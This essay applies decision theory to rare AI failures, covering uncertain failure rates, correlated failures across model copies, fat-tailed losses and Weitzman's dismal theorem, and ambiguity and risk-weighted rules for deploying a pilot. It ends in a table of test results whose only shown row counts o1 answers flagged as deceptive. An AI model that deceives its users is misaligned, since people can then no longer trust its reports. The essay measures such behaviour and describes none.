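An evaluator and a decision-maker may weigh the same catastrophe differently for psychological reasons, but those reasons don't affect its probability. For a single use, a system with an uncertain failure rate is no more dangerous than one with a known rate equal to the uncertain system's expected rate, even though the uncertain rate might turn out to be far higher. Over many uses, the uncertain system can even be safer.

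### A single use

Suppose an evaluator knows that one system fails once in 10,000 uses. A second system either never fails or fails twice in 10,000 uses, and the evaluator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. The chance that the second system fails on its next use is

½ × 0 + ½ × 2/10,000 = 1/10,000

which is the same as for the first. The same holds for any posterior. The chance of failure on the next use is the expected rate, however widely the possible rates are spread around it.

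A declared rate therefore understates the chance of failure on the next use only if it is lower than the expected rate. An evaluator who sees no failures and declares a rate of zero makes this mistake. Declaring the median can also give too low a rate. After 10,000 clean trials and with a uniform prior, the most probable rate is zero, the median is 0.7 in 10,000 and the mean is 1 in 10,000. The gap was much larger in Ord and colleagues' example, where a small chance of a flawed argument made the expected risk about a thousand times the declared one. Uncertainty matters in such cases because it raises the mean. A decision-maker who uses the mean and then adds a margin for uncertainty counts that uncertainty twice, at least when estimating the probability of one failure.

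### Ten thousand uses

Over 10,000 uses, both systems will fail once on average, but the number of failures varies more for the second.

| Failures in 10,000 uses | Known rate of 1 in 10,000 | Even chance of 0 or 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 43% |
| Two or more | 26% | 30% |
| Three or more | 8% | 16% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The second system is less likely to fail even once, because there is an even chance that it cannot fail. If it can, it will fail twice on average, which makes several failures more likely.

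The chance of at least one failure in *m* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *p* is the failure rate. As *p* rises, this chance climbs steeply at first and then levels off toward 100%. Over 10,000 uses, it is 63% if the rate is 1 in 10,000 and 86% if the rate is 2 in 10,000. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000, the average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure is only 43%. Uncertainty about the rate never raises this chance when the average rate stays the same, because the curve is concave and the average of a concave function is never more than its value at the average.

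The chance of three or more failures has the opposite curvature at low rates. Doubling the rate raises it from 8% to 32%, while cutting the rate to zero lowers it by only 8 points, so spreading out the possible rates raises the average chance. This holds only until the expected number of failures reaches about two, where this curve also starts to flatten.

Following the two systems over time also helps explain the first row. Each clean use of the second system is evidence that it is the kind that never fails. After 10,000 clean uses, the chance that it is the faulty kind has fallen from 50% to 12%, and its expected failure rate has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to about a quarter of that. The first system's failure rate stays the same throughout.

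The difference grows with the number of uses. Over 100 uses, each system has about a 1% chance of failing. Over a million, the first is almost certain to fail, while the second has a 50% chance. In the running example, if the expected rate under a uniform prior were the known rate, a million uses without a failure would be practically impossible. Averaging over the posterior instead gives about a 1% chance of no failures.

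If a single failure would be catastrophic, uncertainty about the failure rate lowers the risk of catastrophe over many uses, for a given expected rate. A decision-maker who treats the expected rate as certain will therefore overestimate that risk. This is no reason to test less, since a longer record without failures would lower the expected rate as well as the uncertainty.

Salako and Muhammad reach a compatible result when they look for the worst prior that an evaluator's partial beliefs allow, meaning the one that gives the lowest chance of *m* more clean uses after a clean record. This prior puts all the probability in each range of failure rates at the point nearest to one particular rate. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would rarely fail. The worst prior here is therefore as tightly bunched around that rate as the evaluator's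 beliefs permit. Salako and Muhammad recommend using the chance of *m* more clean uses for systems in which any failure is unacceptable, and give a separate calculation for systems that can tolerate a limited number.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same for both systems. But harm can grow faster than the number of failures. A company that can repair one corrupted database overnight may not survive losing five in the same week. Suppose one failure does 1 unit of harm and harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so two failures do 4 units. The expected harm over 10,000 uses is then 2 units for the system with the known rate and 3 for the other. Uncertainty about the rate raises the expected harm whenever each further failure does more harm than the one before.

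The same uncertainty can therefore count for or against a system. The first row of the table applies to a laboratory assistant whose first serious failure could start a pandemic. The later rows matter more for a customer-service system whose failures are harmless until there are too many for staff to correct.

### Copies that fail together

Developers often run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose 10,000 copies each carry out 1,000 tasks a day, and each fails on 1 task in 10,000. In a round where every copy does one task, one copy fails on average. If the failures are independent, ten or more copies fail in the same round about once in 25 years.

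Now suppose that 1% of each copy's failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty update, that makes every copy fail in the same round. Each copy still fails on 1 task in 10,000, and a round still contains one failure on average. But about once every three years, all 10,000 copies fail together. An evaluator who tests one copy at a time would measure the same rate in both cases and couldn't tell whether copies fail together.

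Statisticians measure such links by the correlation ρ between any two copies. If the number of failures in one copy's task has variance *v*, the variance of the total over *N* copies is

*Nv*[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

In this example ρ is about 1%, and the variance of the total is about 100 times what it would be if the copies were independent. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of extreme events in environmental economics, describe work by Kousky and Cooke on the same problem in disaster insurance. Kousky and Cooke use the term "microcorrelations" for positive correlations small enough for insurers to overlook. These correlations matter more when insurers pool many policies, because pooling averages out only the independent part of the losses. Losses may also be nearly unrelated in ordinary years and coincide in the worst ones. In simulations, these features could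 push the price insurers must charge above what homeowners would pay for full cover.

An uncertain failure rate is itself a shared cause, because all uses of the system have the same unknown rate. In the earlier example, the correlation between failures in any two uses is 0.01%, yet over 10,000 uses it doubles the variance of the number of failures.

As with an uncertain rate, a shared cause makes it less likely that anything fails. If every failure in the example were shared, only one round in 10,000 would contain any failures, compared with 63% of rounds if the copies were independent. This is better for a decision-maker who fears the first failure, but worse for one who fears many at once. It is hard to say how strongly failures are linked in AI systems, but copies of one model have far more in common than the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and even those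 often failed together.

### How bad one failure could be

The size of the harm is uncertain too, and here uncertainty can make an extreme outcome more probable even for a single failure.

Losses from accidents often vary so widely that it is easier to work with their logarithms. Let *y* be the logarithm of the loss from one incident, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation *s*. For a given *s*, the probability density of *y* is proportional to

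(1/*s*) exp[−(*y* − μ)²/2*s*²]

The evaluator has seen *n* incidents, whose average squared distance from μ is *v*. The probability of these observations is proportional to *s*⁻ⁿ exp(−*nv*/2*s*²). A common prior for an unknown standard deviation is 1/*s*, which gives the same answer whatever units the evaluator uses. To get the predictive distribution of the next loss, the evaluator multiplies the three expressions and adds up the result over all values of *s*:

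∫ *s*⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ exp{−[*nv* + (*y* − μ)²]/2*s*²} d*s*

The integral is proportional to

[1 + (*y* − μ)²/*nv*]⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ²

This is a Student-*t* distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. Its tails are fatter than those of a normal distribution because its density falls only as a power of the distance from the mean, while a normal density falls faster than exponentially.

With ten observations, the chance of a result at least four estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 800. For a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, it is 1 in 32,000, or 40 times lower. At eight standard deviations, the chance is 1 in 170,000 when the standard deviation is estimated and less than one in a quadrillion when it is known.

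Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be half the estimate or one and a half times the estimate. A result four estimated standard deviations above the mean almost never happens in the first case and has a 0.38% chance in the second. The average is 0.19%, about 60 times the chance if the estimate were exactly right. Far out in the tail, the probability rises much faster than the standard deviation, so the higher value raises the average more than the lower value reduces it. This averaging widens the expected range of outcomes without the added caution that Peters and colleagues assumed.

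To see how this affects expected harm, suppose the median AI incident costs $1 million, and a loss one standard deviation above the median is ten times as large. A loss of $10 billion is then four standard deviations above the median. The table shows the average loss per incident under different limits on the largest possible loss.

| Largest possible loss | Standard deviation known | Estimated from 100 incidents | Estimated from 10 incidents |
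|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $14 million | $16 million | $450 million |
| $100 trillion | $14 million | $16 million | $1.25 billion |
| No limit | $14 million | Infinite | Infinite |

With ten incidents, most of the expected loss comes from disasters far larger than any observed, so the estimate depends on the limit on losses the evaluator assumes. With 100 incidents, any realistic limit gives nearly the same estimate. All these figures assume that the logarithms of losses follow a normal distribution, which would be hard to confirm from ten incidents.

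### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman built a general argument on the infinite entries in that table. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor people turn out to be then, because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. In a standard economic model, its value is *C*⁻ᵑ, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

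If the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite. If people must estimate the standard deviation from a finite number of observations, the logarithm follows a Student-*t* distribution and the expected value is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and proved it for a wide class of distributions besides the normal.

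The infinity arises because, as consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with the size of the fall in log consumption, while the probability of that fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The product of the two therefore eventually grows without limit. More observations lower the consumption level at which this growth starts, but no finite number of them removes the infinity. If η is 2 and the estimated standard deviation is small, the growth starts at about 0.4% of today's consumption with ten observations, and at about one part in 10²², far less than a grain of rice a year, with 100.

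Weitzman accepted that society would not pay an infinite amount to avoid catastrophe, and made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He derived that minimum from a number that measures how much extra consumption would compensate society for a small added risk of its own destruction, which he compared to the value of a statistical life. If the number is 1,000, people would need 1% more consumption to accept an added risk of 1 in 100,000. In his example, they would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If the number were 100, the same formula would give 33%. Weitzman took about 100 as a rough value for an individual life and thought the value for civilisation was presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

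The theorem could apply to any risk without a known limit on the damage. Weitzman's other candidates include pandemics, strangelets and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change more worrying than the rest, but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". Large asteroids seemed less worrying to him because astronomers know roughly how often they hit the Earth.

### Nordhaus and Pindyck

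The climate economist William Nordhaus was Weitzman's leading critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a longer version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

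Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone isn't enough to make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its former level is proportional to *c*ᵏ, the expected value is finite when *k* is greater than η. Weitzman's distribution has a much fatter tail because its power law applies to the logarithm of consumption.

To estimate *k*, Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. His estimates of *k* were about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the few that exceeded 70%. Taking *k* as 3, he wrote that only a risk aversion of at least 4 would produce an infinite answer. The threshold should be 3, because he estimated *k* from cumulative probabilities but used it in a formula meant for densities.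 A risk aversion of 2 is still below all his estimates, but economists use values from about 1.5 to 4, so the data don't rule out the dismal result. The countries in the data also had neighbours to trade with and receive aid from, which would not be true in a global catastrophe.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.7% chance of more than 20°C, while the thin-tailed one gives 0.0045%. Pindyck found that the thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than the fat-tailed one if there is a ceiling on the value of an extra unit of consumption. The table applies Pindyck's formulas with different ceilings, setting the value of an extra unit to 1 when there is no warming.

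| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| It never stops | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the lower ceiling, 20°C of warming counts as no worse than 5°C, and the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it assigns more probability to moderately severe warming. Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is only one of many possible catastrophes. If there were 12 and each seemed to justify spending 10% of national income, society could not afford all the spending.

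Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that critics can easily remove the infinity by choosing a limit, but the result then depends on that limit. Later work partly supports him. Conte and Kelly report calculations by Newbold and Daigneault in which society should pay 10% of its consumption each year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level, but 99% if it can fall to one ten-millionth. In calculations by Costello and others, however, the figure stayed between 3% and 5% when the maximum possible warming was raised from 20°C to 50°C, because they assumed much milder damage at high temperatures. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

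For someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system, the most useful objection to the theorem is that it does not model policy choices. Nordhaus pointed out that if nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their probability has no bearing on what to do about asteroids, however large the expected loss. Similarly, a deployment decision should depend on how much the system adds to the probability of each level of harm. Refusing to deploy a system does little to prevent a disaster that rival systems would cause anyway. But if the system could cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen, everything it adds to the probability of extreme harm counts, and a record of ten small incidents is weak evidence of how much that is.

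## When should a decision give rare failures more than their expected weight?

Expected utility theory answers "never", if weight means probability. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, where *U*(*x*) is the value of an outcome:

Σ *p*ⱼ*U*(*x*ⱼ)

If the failure rate is uncertain, the decision-maker averages over its posterior distribution to get the probability of each outcome. A catastrophe has far lower utility than a nuisance, so expected utility already accounts for its severity.

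Suppose the developer in the running example, with 10,000 clean trials, proposes a pilot of 100 uses. The pilot is worth $1.5 million, but the company loses $100 million if anything fails. Under a uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure is 100/10,101, or 0.99%. The expected loss is $0.99 million, so the company should run the pilot. But if losing $100 million would cripple the company, it might treat that loss as twice as bad as the dollar amount. The weighted expected loss is then $1.98 million, and the company should refuse. The decision switches when the company treats a failure as equivalent to losing about $152 million.

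In practice, risk analysts often fall short of this standard by being too bold. *Economic (ir)rationality in risk analysis* describes analysts who average over the uncertainty within a risk assessment but ignore the uncertainty about which assessment is correct. It argues that relying only on the most plausible assessment usually leads to taking too much risk. Ord and colleagues' calculation for flawed arguments shows how large the resulting error can be.

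Expected utility theory also has trouble with enormous stakes. If there is no limit to how bad a loss can count as being, a bad enough outcome dominates the decision however improbable it is. If there is a limit, the decision-maker eventually stops caring how much worse a catastrophe gets. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call these faults recklessness and timidity, and note that some alternatives to the theory can have them too.

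### When underestimates cost more

Sometimes a decision-maker has to fix a number in advance and pay for any error. Suppose a company must hire staff to deal with failures before it launches a system. It hires enough for a failure rate *d*. If the true rate θ turns out higher, each unit of shortfall costs *a*, and if it turns out lower, each unit of idle capacity costs *b*. Hiring slightly more staff saves *a* whenever θ is above *d* and wastes *b* whenever it is below. The expected cost is lowest when these balance, which happens when

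P(θ < *d*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If a shortfall in capacity costs 19 times as much as idle capacity, the best failure rate to plan for is the 95th percentile of the posterior. With a uniform prior and 10,000 trials without a failure, that is 0.03%, three times the expected rate. If a shortfall and idle capacity cost the same, the best rate to plan for is the median, which is below the expected rate.

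If the company used 0.03% as the failure rate for the pilot, it would calculate a 2.95% chance of failure and an expected loss of $2.95 million, so it would refuse. But the pilot doesn't have the cost structure that justifies using a quantile, because the company loses $100 million if something fails and nothing extra for having misjudged the rate. An evaluator who reports the 95th percentile without knowing how it will be used may be giving the wrong estimate for the decision.

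High quantiles aren't always cautious either. If an evaluator is 96% sure that a failure rate is one in a million but sees a 4% chance that it is one in 100, the 95th percentile is one in a million, while the expected rate is about 400 times higher. Expected rates for different kinds of failure can be added to get the expected total, but quantiles generally can't. With 20 kinds of failure, each with a 95th percentile of 0.03%, the 95th percentiles sum to 0.6%, but the 95th percentile of the total rate is only about 0.28% if the uncertainties are independent.

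Parulekar and Liu proposed a different asymmetric loss in 2026 for scoring methods that estimate rare events. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *p*, the loss is

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)⁻ᵅ d*t*, from *q* to *p*

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when a method returns zero. The parameter α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low produces the same loss as one ten times too high. The loss from the low estimate is about 4.8 times as large when α is 2, 100 times as large when α is 3, and about 350,000 times as large when α is 6. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

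The staffing cost rewards exaggeration, but under this loss the best report is the expected rate, whatever the value of α, because the derivative of the expected loss with respect to *p* is proportional to *p* minus the mean of *q*. So an evaluator can care far more about underestimates and still report an unadjusted number. But when Parulekar and Liu average the loss over many events, they weight each event by a power of its true probability, and an evaluator who is unsure of that probability can then gain by shifting the estimate. With α at 3 and no extra weight for rarity, an evaluator with the pilot's posterior would score best by reporting twice the expected rate.

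### When the odds are unknown

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) illustrates them with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $10 if the ball drawn is black than if it is red, which suggests that they think black is more likely. But they would also rather win if it is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow, which suggests that they think red is more likely.

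Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows both choices. The decision-maker considers a set *C* of probability distributions and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst:

*V* = min E*ₚ*[*U*], over all *P* in *C*

For the urn, *C* contains every possible mix of red and yellow.

| The bet pays $10 if the ball is | Expected payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|
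| Black | $3.33 |
| Red | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | $6.67 |

The rule doesn't specify the set, and its recommendation for the pilot depends on which set the company uses. If the set contains only the posteriors from the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the uniform prior gives the higher expected loss, $0.99 million, and the company runs the pilot. If it contains every rate up to the 95% upper confidence bound, the expected loss is $2.95 million and the company refuses. If it contains every rate from 0 to 100%, no test record could persuade the company to run the pilot.

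In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less extreme version, the smooth model. It keeps a probability μ for each distribution in the set and calculates

Σ μ(*P*) φ(E*ₚ*[*U*])

If φ is a straight line, the model is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downward, possible rates that make the option look bad count for more than those that make it look good. A convenient choice is φ(*x*) = −*e*⁻ᵃˣ, with *x* in millions of dollars. When *a* is 0.5, the pilot must bring in at least $1.35 million to be worth the risk, so the company runs it. When *a* is 1, it must bring in $2.55 million, so the company refuses. The probability of failure is 0.99% in both cases, but the model penalises the spread of possible rates, which does not affect that probability.

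Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such preferences lead to choices people would be embarrassed to defend. Suppose someone prefers to bet on red or yellow, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The probability of black could now be anywhere from a third to 1, and the probability of red anywhere from 0 to two thirds, so the worst-case rule tells them to switch from red to black. They have then in effect bet on black or yellow, which they had valued at only $3.33, compared with $6.67 for red or yellow. If they foresee this, they will pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Otherwise, they may pay a small fee for the chance to choose later, and end up with a bet they could have had for free.

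Someone following the worst-case rule can avoid switching by sticking to the original plan, but then money they have already spent affects their choice. Suppose the $10 prize for yellow costs extra. They will buy it for $3 but not for $4. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, they bet on red if they bought the prize and on black if they didn't, even though they face the same choice either way.

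A decision-maker who follows a worst-case rule could turn down a free test of an AI system because the results might make them abandon a plan they now prefer. Free information never makes a single decision-maker who maximizes expected utility worse off on average.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit that is useful in everyday life but misapplied to a laboratory urn. In a horse race or a used-car sale, the other side often knows more or can change the odds, so the offer of a bet "tends to be bad news". But nobody can manipulate the balls in the urn after the bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the people who could combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it.

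This explanation supports caution about a chatbot whose users try to break its safeguards. They will look for the inputs on which it fails most often, so planning for a failure rate well above the tested average is sensible. The explanation also supports caution when the developer paid for the tests, because the developer may know of problems that the decision-maker doesn't. It doesn't support caution about a coding assistant that occasionally deletes a file by accident, because no opponent is choosing how often that happens.

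Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the models that followed Ellsberg's article, consider ambiguity common in the real world, where nobody states the probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *REJOINDER*, concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. That gap matters when testing has found no failures, because the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. It is a good reason to compare several priors, but a weaker reason to always act on the most pessimistic one.

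### Caring about the worst outcome

A person can know all the odds and still dislike a gamble because of its worst outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) points out that expected utility theory doesn't allow a decision-maker to care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum.

Her alternative starts from another way of writing expected utility. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Start with the worst, then add each improvement multiplied by the probability *P*ⱼ of doing at least that well:

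*u*₁ + Σ *P*ⱼ(*u*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ₋₁)

Risk-weighted expected utility replaces each *P*ⱼ with *r*(*P*ⱼ). The function *r* must be continuous and strictly increasing, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1 (*Buchak on risk and rationality*, 2014). For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) is less than *p* at probabilities between 0 and 1, as with *r*(*p*) = *p*², so they give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome.

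In the pilot, the worst outcome is a net loss of $98.5 million, and there is a 99.01% chance of doing $100 million better. Ordinary expected utility is −98.5 + 99.01, a gain of $0.51 million. If the company squares the 99.01% probability, the result is −98.5 + 98.03, a loss of $0.47 million, so it refuses the pilot. When the chance of failure is small, squaring the chance of success has almost the same effect as doubling the chance of failure.

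Buchak's formula resembles Quiggin's, which is mainly used to describe how people choose, but she defends hers as a way to choose well. Philosophers are still developing Buchak's approach. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, emphasises that an outcome's weight depends partly on the chance of getting something strictly better.

That dependence causes trouble when it is unclear what counts as an outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, discuss the Allais paradox, which Buchak's theory is meant to explain. In the paradox, people accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for certainty. But a sum of money is itself a gamble on what it will buy and how life will turn out. When Thoma and Weisberg describe the outcomes this way, the theory favours risk instead of avoiding it in one natural version of the problem. The pilot has the same ambiguity,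 because a $100 million failure might lead to anything from a quiet settlement to the end of the company.

The theory's answer can also depend on how many decisions someone considers together. Suppose a funder with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is offered 1,000 pilots like this one, each of a different system that fails independently of the others. The funder would refuse every pilot when considering them one at a time, but would accept all 1,000 as a package, because the losses largely average out and the package is worth about $0.33 million per pilot. Losses from pilots of the same model would not average out this way, because the pilots could all fail together.

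In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to two other critics and rejects their claim that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. One of them, Richard Pettigrew, also argues that expected utility can describe the preferences she defends. If he is right, a decision-maker should count its dread of the worst outcome as part of its utility, and shouldn't then use *r* as well.

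### Losses that cannot be recovered

Peters approaches the problem by looking at how gains and losses compound over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) gives the example of a gambler whose wealth rises by 50% whenever a coin lands heads and falls by 40% whenever it lands tails. The average result of one toss is a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% per toss in the long run. After 100 tosses, the typical gambler has about half a percent of the starting amount left, while a few extremely lucky gamblers raise the average across all possible gamblers to about 130 times the starting amount.

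Peters (2012), in *Time for a Change*, explains that a large loss limits what a person can stake afterwards, and bankruptcy excludes them altogether. He therefore recommends choosing the option under which wealth grows fastest over time. If gains and losses multiply wealth, that means maximising the expected value of

log(wealth after / wealth before)

The pilot raises expected growth for a company worth $1 billion, so that company should go ahead. A company worth $120 million should refuse, because a failure would take most of its wealth. The break-even point is a company worth about $166 million. A company worth $98.5 million or less would have nothing left after a failure, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no benefit could justify the pilot even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion, which is hard to accept as practical advice.

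Peters and colleagues offer this concern with time as another reason why people might behave as if extreme events were more probable. But the growth rule changes how much a loss counts, not its probability. Peters and Adamou show that the rule is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that depends on how wealth changes over time. The function is logarithmic if gains and losses multiply wealth, and linear if they add to it or subtract from it. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* shows that, for an investor dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one, the growth rule recommends the same investment as expected utility with a risk aversion of 1. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should put half as much into the risky asset, but the growth rule can't represent that preference.

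Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility applies even to a decision that one person makes once, and doesn't require anyone to experience the average of the possible outcomes. They also construct a case in which the growth rule gives an answer almost nobody would accept. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Option A is certain to divide their wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Option B multiplies their wealth by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of destroying practically all of it. B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million. But the possible loss in B is so extreme that B's average growth rate is lower than A's, so the growth rule recommends A.

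Over enough rounds, someone who kept choosing B would almost certainly suffer the disaster. The example shows that the rule can mislead when there are few rounds. A 1% annual risk of irrecoverable catastrophe leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century, so a society that makes a decision repeatedly has good reason to consider the whole sequence. Expected utility can also account for the whole sequence, by counting everything the society would lose after the catastrophe as part of the loss.

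The growth rule also doesn't specify whose wealth should grow. A company with little money can lose no more than it has, even if its system harms thousands of people. Maximising the growth of the company's wealth ignores any harm to others that the company doesn't have to pay for.

### The same pilot under each rule

The table shows the minimum benefit needed to approve the pilot under each rule, and the decision under that rule when the benefit is $1.5 million. Every rule uses the posterior from the uniform prior except the two worst-case rules, which use a set of possibilities.

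| Rule | Smallest benefit that justifies the pilot | Decision at $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, loss counted as $100 million | $0.99 million | Run it |
| Expected utility, loss counted as $200 million | $1.98 million | Refuse |
| 95th percentile used as the rate | $2.95 million | Refuse |
| Worst of the uniform and Jeffreys priors | $0.99 million | Run it |
| Worst of all rates up to the 95% bound | $2.95 million | Refuse |
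| Smooth model, *a* = 0.5 | $1.35 million | Run it |
| Smooth model, *a* = 1 | $2.55 million | Refuse |
| Risk-weighted utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | $1.97 million | Refuse |
| Growth rule, company worth $1 billion | $1.04 million | Run it |
| Growth rule, company worth $120 million | $2.05 million | Refuse |

A board's decision depends at least as much on the settings of its rule, such as the set of priors or the curve of *r*, as on which rule it follows. The board can't get most of these settings from the test record.

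None of these cautious settings reproduces the inverse-S pattern, because that pattern gives extra weight to small chances of good outcomes as well as bad ones. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10. A person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would value it at two cents. The growth rule puts it slightly below $2. The worst-case rule and the smooth model put it at exactly $2 if utility is proportional to money, since the odds are known. Using the 95th percentile for both prizes and disasters could raise the weight of both, but someone who fears disappointment would use a low percentile for prizes. Buchak's conditions allow *r* to have an inverse-S shape, but caution would explain only the extra weight on small chances of bad outcomes.

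### Counting the same uncertainty twice

When a decision passes through several people in an organisation, each may add a margin for the same uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator reports the 95th percentile, 0.03%, because the true rate may be higher than expected. The risk department doubles the $100 million loss, also because the rate is uncertain. The board then follows a worst-case rule and doubles the rate to 0.06%, because earlier declared rates have been wrong by a factor of two. The chance of failure in the pilot is now 5.8% and the loss is $200 million, so the expected loss is $11.6 million. Nobody decided on the combined increase, which is nearly 12 times the original $0.99 million.

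Whether an adjustment double counts depends on the reason for it. If the risk department had doubled the loss because losing $100 million would cripple the company, it would have corrected the utility, which the evaluator hadn't adjusted. If the board had raised the rate because users' requests differ from the test prompts, it would have added information missing from the posterior. Both adjustments would belong in an expected-utility calculation. The posterior already includes uncertainty about the rate, so each further allowance for it needs a separate justification, such as one of the rules above.

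As with the counting rule, the remedy is for evaluators to leave out the margin and for one identifiable person to decide how cautious to be. An organisation can also check whether a margin reflects uncertainty about the failure rate or an attitude to risk by imagining much more evidence. After 100 failures in a million trials, the expected rate would still be about 1 in 10,000, but the 95th percentile would be only 17% above it instead of three times as high. A risk-weighted rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would still treat the chance of failure as roughly twice as large, however much testing was done, because the doubling expresses an attitude to risk.

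### What caution costs, and when to keep testing

Caution also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If 1,000 companies with unrelated systems each refused the pilot, they would avoid about ten failures, costing $990 million in total, but give up benefits worth $1.5 billion. Parulekar and Liu point out that overestimating failure rates can also cause false alarms and lead auditors to look in the wrong places.

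Extra caution can even lead to more failures, a danger that Winkler and colleagues saw in comparing systems by their upper bounds. Suppose the pilot would replace an older system known to fail once in 5,000 uses, which gives a 1.98% chance of failure over 100 uses. A decision-maker who compares this with the new system's 95th percentile, 2.95%, will keep the old one. But the new system's chance of failure is 0.99%, so keeping the old one doubles the risk. A fair comparison applies the same rule to both options and doesn't assume that refusing the new system is safe.

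Sometimes the decision-maker can wait and learn more instead of choosing a margin. Suppose the evaluator could run another 10,000 trials before the pilot, in conditions where a failure does no harm. Under the current posterior, there is about a 50% chance that all of them succeed, which would halve the expected loss from the pilot. The pilot would still be worth running after one or two failures, but there is about a one in eight chance of three or more, which would make it not worth running.

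The tests have value because they might prevent the company from running a pilot it would regret. Averaged over all possible results, they are worth about $120,000, or $12 per trial. An expected-utility decision-maker should buy the trials before the pilot if they cost less than this, even though the pilot already looks worthwhile, and otherwise run the pilot without them. A decision-maker who insists on the 95th percentile would refuse the pilot today but run it after another 10,000 clean trials, when the required benefit would fall to $1.49 million.

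Waiting has a further advantage when a catastrophe would be irreversible, because a company that holds off today can still deploy next year but can't undo a catastrophe. This can justify delay without assigning the catastrophe any extra probability. The size of the advantage is limited by what the company can learn in the meantime. At the target of one catastrophe in ten trillion uses, it would learn almost nothing from another 10,000 clean trials, so delay would be worthwhile only if it produced some other kind of evidence.

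## What should a safety case report, and how should the decision use it?

A board needs the test record behind each declared rate, whichever rule it follows, but developers often publish only part of that record. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound that each of several published results supports. The o1 and o4-mini results come from a collection by Reichherzer and colleagues, and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

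| What the evaluator counted | Failures | Trials | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1: answers flagged as deceptive | about 170 | 100,000 | 0.17% | 0.19% |
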